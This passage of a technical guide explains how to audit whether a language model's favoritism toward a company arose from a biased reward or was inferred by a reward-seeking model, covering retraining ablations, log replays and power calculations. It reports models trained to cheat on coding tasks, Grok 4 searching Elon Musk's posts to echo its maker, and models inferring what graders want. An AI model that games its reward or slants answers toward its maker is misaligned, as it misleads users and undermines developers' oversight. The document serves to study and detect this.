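This may not happen in every training run. The forum user vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but an investigator shouldn't assume that a model seeks reward just because it went through reinforcement learning. The type of training also seems to matter. Højmark and colleagues tested models that others had trained to cheat on coding tasks. The average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi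 K2.5.

### Why varied training may favor general aims

Training can spread an aim without rewarding it directly. In a simulation with GRPO, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that traits became more common when they were positively correlated with reward and less common when they were negatively correlated. An aim such as working out what the grader wants could spread this way if rollouts that follow it tend to score well.

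Varied training could encourage a general aim like reward-seeking because that aim is useful in more environments than a narrow habit is. Apollo Research's Trait Selection Decomposition framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking prevail even if it starts out very rare.

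In a hypothetical example, a narrow habit starts with odds of 1 to 100 and the general strategy with odds of 1 to 1,000,000. Whenever one of them helps, the update raises its odds by 1 percent. If all 1,000 updates come from one environment, both odds grow about 21,000-fold and the habit stays far ahead. If the updates are spread evenly over 100 environments, each with its own habit, every habit gets only 10 updates and reaches odds of about 0.011. The general strategy benefits from all 1,000 and reaches about 0.021, nearly twice as high.

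This argument assumes that what the model learns in one environment carries over fully to the others. If it doesn't, the general strategy loses much of its advantage. The argument is also only about the aim. Whom the aim will favor depends on what the model believes about its grader or maker.

### Grok and its owner's views

Grok may be a real example of inferred favoritism. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's posts when they asked for its opinion on a disputed subject. According to a post on X by Musk's company, xAI, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, but it knew that xAI had made it, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said to match their position. xAI responded by changing Grok's system prompt.

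On this account, nobody had to reward the model for agreeing with Musk. It only had to identify who made it and infer that it should speak for its maker. The programmer Simon Willison reported that asking whom "one" should support in a conflict, instead of whom "you" support, could produce a very different answer. This fits xAI's explanation, because only the "you" question asks for Grok's own view.

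The evidence doesn't rule out a biased reward. xAI did not publish a comparison of training rewards for answers that agreed and disagreed with Musk, and a grader that preferred agreement could have taught Grok to search for his posts. Changing the system prompt doesn't show whether this happened, because an instruction can suppress a habit whatever its origin. Users could at least see Grok's searches, whereas a model that already knew its owner's views from pretraining could have adopted them without searching.

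### Telling an inferred preference from a rewarded one

The method from Højmark and colleagues could be adapted to study favoritism, though no one has yet done so. The investigator would train two copies of the model on invented documents about firm X and a comparable rival. In the first copy's documents, the grader scores recommendations of firm X higher, while users prefer the rival. In the second copy's documents, the firms' roles are reversed. Both sets of documents mention the two firms equally often, so familiarity with a name shouldn't produce a difference between the copies.

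The table shows three hypothetical results. The gap is the difference in log-odds between the two copies, and the average measures the preference for firm X that remains whichever firm the grader supposedly favors. An average of zero means no preference.

| Model | Recommends X when the grader favors X | Recommends X when the grader favors the rival | Gap | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
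| A | 80% | 76% | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| B | 80% | 24% | 2.54 | 0.12 |
| C | 90% | 60% | 1.79 | 1.30 |

Model A recommends firm X almost regardless of what it infers about the grader, as expected if a reward had taught the preference directly. Pretraining could also have produced this result, so the investigator still needs to look for an uplift in the log. Model B recommends whichever firm it infers the grader prefers. Model C does some of both.

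If the suspected aim is to please the model's maker, the documents should instead vary what the maker prefers. Lehr and colleagues used a simpler method and changed the identity in GPT-4o's prompt. But a prompt may just lead a model to play a role, and a capable model may recognize the instruction as a test. Højmark and colleagues put the beliefs into training documents partly to avoid these problems.

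A large gap shows that the model would follow such a belief, but the investigator also needs evidence that the model held it when the favoritism developed. That evidence could come from the model's reasoning or from training documents about whom the grader or maker prefers. A small gap can also mislead if the model didn't adopt the new belief. Højmark and colleagues found that models often failed to recall the invented facts in some environments, so the investigator should check recall in the same tasks that measure the preference.

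Another test would use news that the model can't have seen in training. The investigator could tell one copy of the model that firm X has just bought a small software company, and tell a second copy that a rival bought it. If the model is trying to serve firm X, its recommendations should shift toward the small company only in the first case. A habit of writing firm X's name should not cause this shift. The shift would be suggestive at best, because a rewarded liking for firm X could also extend to anything associated with the firm.

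The investigator should test each behavior separately, since a model can learn some preferences directly from reward and infer others. The model that Marks and colleagues trained put chocolate in recipes because training had rewarded it for doing so. It ended poems with a stanza about the poem itself because it had inferred that reward models would like such stanzas. Correcting the reward for chocolate would not have removed that inference.

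## Confirming a suspected source by changing rewards and retraining

Suppose a tone score gave extra reward to answers that named firm X, and the model's favoritism rose while that score was in use. The developer may also have added new shopping prompts in the same week, and those could have taught the preference instead. High influence scores wouldn't show which was responsible, since they can reflect gradient size or how typical an answer is. The investigator has to change the suspected cause, retrain the model and see whether the favoritism changes too.

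Researchers have made this kind of change by removing episodes, removing part of a reward, and replaying a recorded log with different rewards. None of the experiments involved a preference for a company or politician.

### Removing the suspected episodes

Nautiyal tried the first approach on the planted reply QZXBT, in runs that closely matched the main experiment except that the bonus applied throughout training. Removing the rollouts that had received the bonus and then retraining lowered the share of 20 test prompts that produced the reply by 0.350, 0.150 and 0.300 in three runs. Removing an equal number of other rollouts at random changed the share by 0.000 each time. The random removal is needed as a control because training on less data might weaken the behavior regardless of which rollouts are removed.

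The counts are small, with a drop of 0.150 amounting to three prompts. The runs also predate the checks that later revealed a run with mixed-up files. In one run, the policy still gave the reply to about 65 percent of the prompts after the removal, because the supervised warm-up had already taught the association. The drop therefore measures what the rewarded rollouts added, and the warm-up accounts for at least some of the remaining replies.

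The random control may also have been too easy to beat, because some of the removed rollouts may have come from groups with equal rewards and so had no influence on training. A stricter control would remove rollouts only from groups with unequal rewards.

The result also depends on whether the investigator recomputes the advantages after removing rollouts. In the earlier example of four answers, answers 2 and 4 name firm X and get a bonus. If the investigator removes both but keeps the recorded advantages, answers 1 and 3 stay at −0.45 and −1.34. Training still discourages answers that leave out the firm, and half of the push toward naming it remains. If the investigator recomputes the advantages from the two remaining answers, they become +1 and −1, and the push disappears.

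Removing episodes can't show that the grader was biased. If a fair grader gave firm X's answers high scores because they were better, removing those answers would also weaken the preference.

### Removing only the biased part of the reward

Kim and Choi kept the episodes and changed the reward. In their experiments, two students wrote invented words or numbers for judges that loved different animals. They had both judges score every list and split each student's reward into two parts:

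$$r = c + \alpha s, \qquad c = \frac{r_{\text{own}} + r_{\text{other}}}{2}, \qquad s = \frac{r_{\text{own}} - r_{\text{other}}}{2}$$

Here $r_{\text{own}}$ is the score from the student's own judge and $r_{\text{other}}$ is the score from the other judge. With $\alpha = 1$, each student gets its own judge's score as usual, and with $\alpha = 0$, both students get the average of the two scores. The table shows the transfer $S$ for the sloth and lemur judges. $S$ is positive when the students' preferences moved toward their judges' animals. Each row covers eight pairs of runs, and the changes are calculated from unrounded values.

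| Condition | $S$ with usual reward | $S$ with $\alpha = 0$ | Change | Distance the policy moved, usual reward / $\alpha = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented words, fine-tuned judge | +0.073 | −0.034 | −0.107 ($p = 0.023$) | 1.13 / 1.04 |
| Numbers, judge with a system prompt | +0.089 | +0.004 | −0.084 ($p = 0.031$) | 0.92 / 0.89 |

Both values with $\alpha = 0$ are compatible with zero. This is partly due to the design, since two students with identical rewards should show no transfer on average. The last column is more informative. It shows that the policies moved almost as far from their starting point as before, so the transfer didn't disappear merely because the students had stopped learning. Shuffling the scores within each group would have been a worse test, because it would also have removed the part of the reward that taught the students the required format.

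Doubling the judges' difference ($\alpha = 2$) didn't significantly change the transfer in either condition. This isn't strong evidence against the difference as a cause, because dividing by the rewards' standard deviation can cancel the effect of changing a bonus's size. For the same reason, halving a bonus for firm X might leave the favoritism as strong as before, so the investigator should remove the bonus completely.

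If the bonus is a separate reward component, the investigator can set its weight to zero. If it is part of a judge's score, the investigator can replace firm X's name with a rival's before the judge scores the answer. This removes the whole bonus, and averaging over several rivals makes the result less dependent on any one of them. Averaging the scores for firm X and the rival, by analogy with Kim and Choi's method, would remove only half of the bonus. An answer worth 0.70 that scores 0.90 because it names firm X would average 0.80, while an equally good answer that names no firm would still get 0.70.

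This correction affects only the name, so favoritism from another rewarded feature, such as confident language, may remain. It can also reduce learning in general, because the bonus may have been the only difference in reward within some groups. The investigator should therefore check how far each policy moved, as Kim and Choi did.

### Replaying a log with different rewards

Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, replayed the training of a simulated self-driving car. Its policy was a table with a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each situation $s$, and the car chose the action with the highest value. Each recorded update changed one entry:

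$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next situation, $\eta$ is the step size and $\gamma = 0.98$ gives slightly less weight to later rewards. If the episode ended with that action, the term with $\gamma$ drops out.

Because the log contained all of these quantities, the researchers could reproduce the trained table exactly, then repeat the calculation after altering the updates that involved a safety problem, such as leaving the road or failing to yield to a pedestrian. One replay skipped these updates, and the other kept them but removed the penalty.

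The table shows how many of 40 test drives reached the goal in the three training stages where the replays made a clear difference.

| Stage | Original training | Unsafe events skipped | Penalties removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In the other three stages, the results differed by at most two drives. Removing the penalties did at least as much harm as skipping the events, probably because an action that led off the road still earned credit for the progress made before the car left the road. Changing an episode's reward is therefore a different experiment from deleting the episode.

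Irfan and colleagues also separated these effects for a single event. In one situation, the car preferred braking and steering left over accelerating straight ahead, by 6.14. Skipping one earlier event, in which the car drove off the road, reversed this to a preference of 1.49 for going straight. Keeping the event but removing its penalty left a preference of 0.48 for braking. The penalty therefore contributed 5.66 and the rest of the event 1.97. In 46 of 47 decisions that preceded failures in the altered replays, a small group of unsafe events (usually just one) explained the original car's choice.

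The results on the full task call for some caution. Unsafe events made up about 22 percent of that stage's log, and the researchers didn't test removing the same number of events at random. They trained each stage only once. Many of the car's choices were near ties, with a median difference of 0.009 between the two best actions, so small edits could easily change them.

In a language model, one update can affect behavior in many situations, so the effects of individual training events are harder to separate. A developer with a complete record could still replay GRPO training with corrected rewards, but only on the recorded rollouts.

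| Change | Question it answers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Remove episodes and retrain | Did these episodes strengthen the preference? | The preference may fall even if the grader was fair |
| Correct the reward and retrain | Did the biased part of the reward strengthen the preference? | The policy may simply learn less |
| Replay the log with corrected rewards | What did the bias contribute, given the recorded rollouts? | The rollouts don't respond to the correction |

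### A test with four arms

To test a suspected cause of favoritism toward firm X, the investigator could start from the last checkpoint before the favoritism rose and train four versions, or arms:

1. The reward and episodes stay as they were.
2. The part of the reward that favors firm X is gone.
3. The reward stays the same, but the training code drops the suspected episodes.
4. The reward stays the same, and the code drops an equal number of other episodes at random.

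Retraining produces new rollouts, so the third arm needs a rule for which rollouts to drop instead of a list of old episodes. For example, the code could drop every shopping-task rollout that names firm X. At each step, the fourth arm drops the same number of rollouts from similar tasks, choosing only from groups with unequal rewards. Both arms then recompute the advantages.

The investigator then gives every finished model the same entity-swap test, on questions that training didn't use. A suitable score is the log-probability of recommending firm X minus the average for several comparable rivals. It is best to choose this score before training starts, because an investigator who tries ten measures afterward may find one that shows the expected effect by luck. The table shows how to interpret the main patterns.

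| Original reward | Bias removed | Suspected episodes removed | Random episodes removed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Low | High | The biased reward taught the preference through these episodes |
| High | High | Low | High | These episodes taught it for another reason, such as better answers |
| High | Low | High | High | The biased reward taught it, but mostly through other episodes |
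| High | High | High | High | It came from elsewhere, such as earlier training or an inference about the maker |
| High | Low | Low | Low | Less training may be enough to weaken it |

### Why one run per arm is too few

In Nautiyal's three main runs, which differed only in their random seeds, the rates of the planted reply (100, 40 and 70 percent) have a standard deviation of 0.30. The difference between two independent runs therefore has a standard deviation of

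$$\sqrt{0.30^2 + 0.30^2} \approx 0.42$$

Suppose removing the biased reward lowers the behavior by 0.30 on average. If results are normally distributed and each arm has one run, the corrected run will show at least as much of the behavior as the unchanged run about 24 percent of the time. If the correction does nothing, the two runs will still differ by 0.30 or more about 48 percent of the time.

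The number of runs needed per arm, for 80 percent power and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, is about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ is the true effect. With both equal to 0.30, each arm needs 16 runs, for a total of 64. Detecting a drop of 0.15 would take 63 runs per arm. *What Broke & Why* makes the same calculation for ordinary benchmark scores. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, confirming a 2-point gain takes about 99 runs per arm.

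The guide also warns against using the standard deviation across test questions, which doesn't show how much a repeated training run would differ. In Nautiyal's experiment, having only 20 test prompts probably accounts for about a tenth of the variance, so adding more would not have helped much. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation between runs. If the true value were 0.20, seven runs per arm would be enough to detect a drop of 0.30.

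Using the same seeds in every arm can greatly reduce the noise in a comparison. In the GRPO runs described in *WinDOM* (2026), the seed determined which prompts were selected, their order and the random choices in the rollouts. If two arms share these, some of the random variation affects both and cancels out. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared GRPO with a variant on three shared seeds. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the variant scored 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points higher. These differences have a standard deviation of 0.17, while independent runs with the reported spreads would give about 0.76.

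Pairing also strengthens Nautiyal's removal results if the arms shared seeds. Even with only three runs, a paired test on the drops of 0.350, 0.150 and 0.300 gives $p \approx 0.047$, just under the usual 0.05 threshold.

Sharing seeds doesn't always help this much, because the policies generate different rollouts as soon as their parameters differ. Kim and Choi used paired runs throughout and still found large differences between pairs. With $n$ pairs, they could reliably detect effects as small as about $2.8/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations of the paired differences, or about 1 standard deviation with eight pairs and 0.44 with 40.

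How much repeated runs differ also depends on what the investigator measures. In *WinDOM*, three runs of the best model differed in accuracy by less than a percentage point. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that changing only the seed when fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model could affect results more than any change it tested to the data or recipe. Yet all three of its repeated runs reasoned in Greek, as intended. Repeating the unchanged arm a few times first would show how much the firm-X score varies.

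### Cheaper tests

Few developers could afford 64 long training runs of a large model. Using a smaller model makes many seeds affordable, and a positive result would show that the reward *can* teach the preference. A negative result would be weaker evidence, because a small policy might never name firm X and so never earn the bonus. Hidden preferences are even harder to study with a smaller model, because their transfer seems to depend on the judge and the policy being copies of the same model.

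Continuing from a late checkpoint with a corrected reward tests whether the correction repairs the model. If the favoritism remains, the old reward may still have caused it, because a fair reward doesn't penalize a habit that looks harmless. And if the policy names firm X in nearly every answer, few groups of sampled answers will contain an alternative for training to favor. *WinDOM* reports a related problem in which further GRPO steps didn't fix a policy that had too much supervised training beforehand. Similarly, the goblins that remained in GPT-5.5 don't rule out the personality reward as their source, because that model began training before OpenAI found the cause.

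A short continuation from an early checkpoint is more useful for finding the cause. Training for 50 steps with and without the bonus can show which way the bonus pushes the policy at that stage. The runs can't be too short, though, because in Kim and Choi's 80-step runs, the outcome for each seed developed between steps 24 and 48. A short test also can't show how far the preference would grow over a full run or whether it would spread to other tasks.

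The check that takes the least compute requires no training. The policy writes 16 answers to each question, and the original and corrected graders each pick the best one. If the original grader's picks name firm X more often than the corrected grader's, the original reward favors the firm among answers the policy already writes. Retraining is still needed to test whether the policy learns from that difference.

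### Auditing the corrected reward

Even if removing the bonus reduces the favoritism, the corrected reward may cause another problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* showed this with answer length. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward. They used three penalty settings with four seeds each.

| Measure | No penalty | Medium penalty | Large penalty |
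|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open questions | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also became more confident and less accurate on open questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed close to those of the original model, so GRPO alone didn't cause the change. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 0.29 to 0.52 for the large penalty.

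The suggested explanation is that the policy dropped expressions of doubt because they use up tokens and reward models tend to penalize them. The researchers didn't directly test whether the reward for confidence drove the change.

A similar shift could happen after a correction for firm X. For a policy that has reached the best balance between reward and staying close to its starting point, removing a small bonus $b$ for feature 1 changes the average of feature $j$ by about

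$$\Delta_j \approx -\frac{b}{\beta}\,\operatorname{Cov}(\phi_1, \phi_j)$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting, and the covariance measures how the two features occur together in the policy's own answers. This adapts a formula that *Reward Bias Substitution* derives for normally distributed features.

Suppose the policy names firm X in 30 percent of answers and names only its main product in another 20 percent. The covariance between these two outcomes is $0 - 0.30 \times 0.20 = -0.06$. With $b/\beta = 0.2$, removing the bonus lowers mentions of the firm by about 4 percentage points but raises product-only mentions by about 1.2 points, even if naming the product has no effect on the grader's score. An investigator who counted only the firm's name would overstate how much the favoritism had fallen.

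This side effect depends on the policy's answers, so testing the grader on fixed texts can't reliably predict it. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that the same corrected reward can cleanly fix the bias with one starting policy and cause a harmful substitution with another, even though every score on the fixed texts is identical. The paper also surveys 30 published works on correcting reward biases, none of which reported enough evidence to rule out a substitution.

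Pooled results can also hide a failed correction. The researchers tested a published correction for length on five reward models. Across all prompts, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, which GRPO compares, all four newer models now favored shorter answers, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. A correction for firm X could likewise look fair on average while penalizing the firm within each task.

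The paper recommends testing a corrected reward by using it to pick the best of several answers or in a short GRPO training run, with at least two different starting policies. For firm X, the investigator should repeat the entity swaps on the newly trained models and include the firm's products, its owner and its rivals. The investigator should also check the models' confidence and accuracy, and whether they still recommend firm X to customers for whom it is the best choice.
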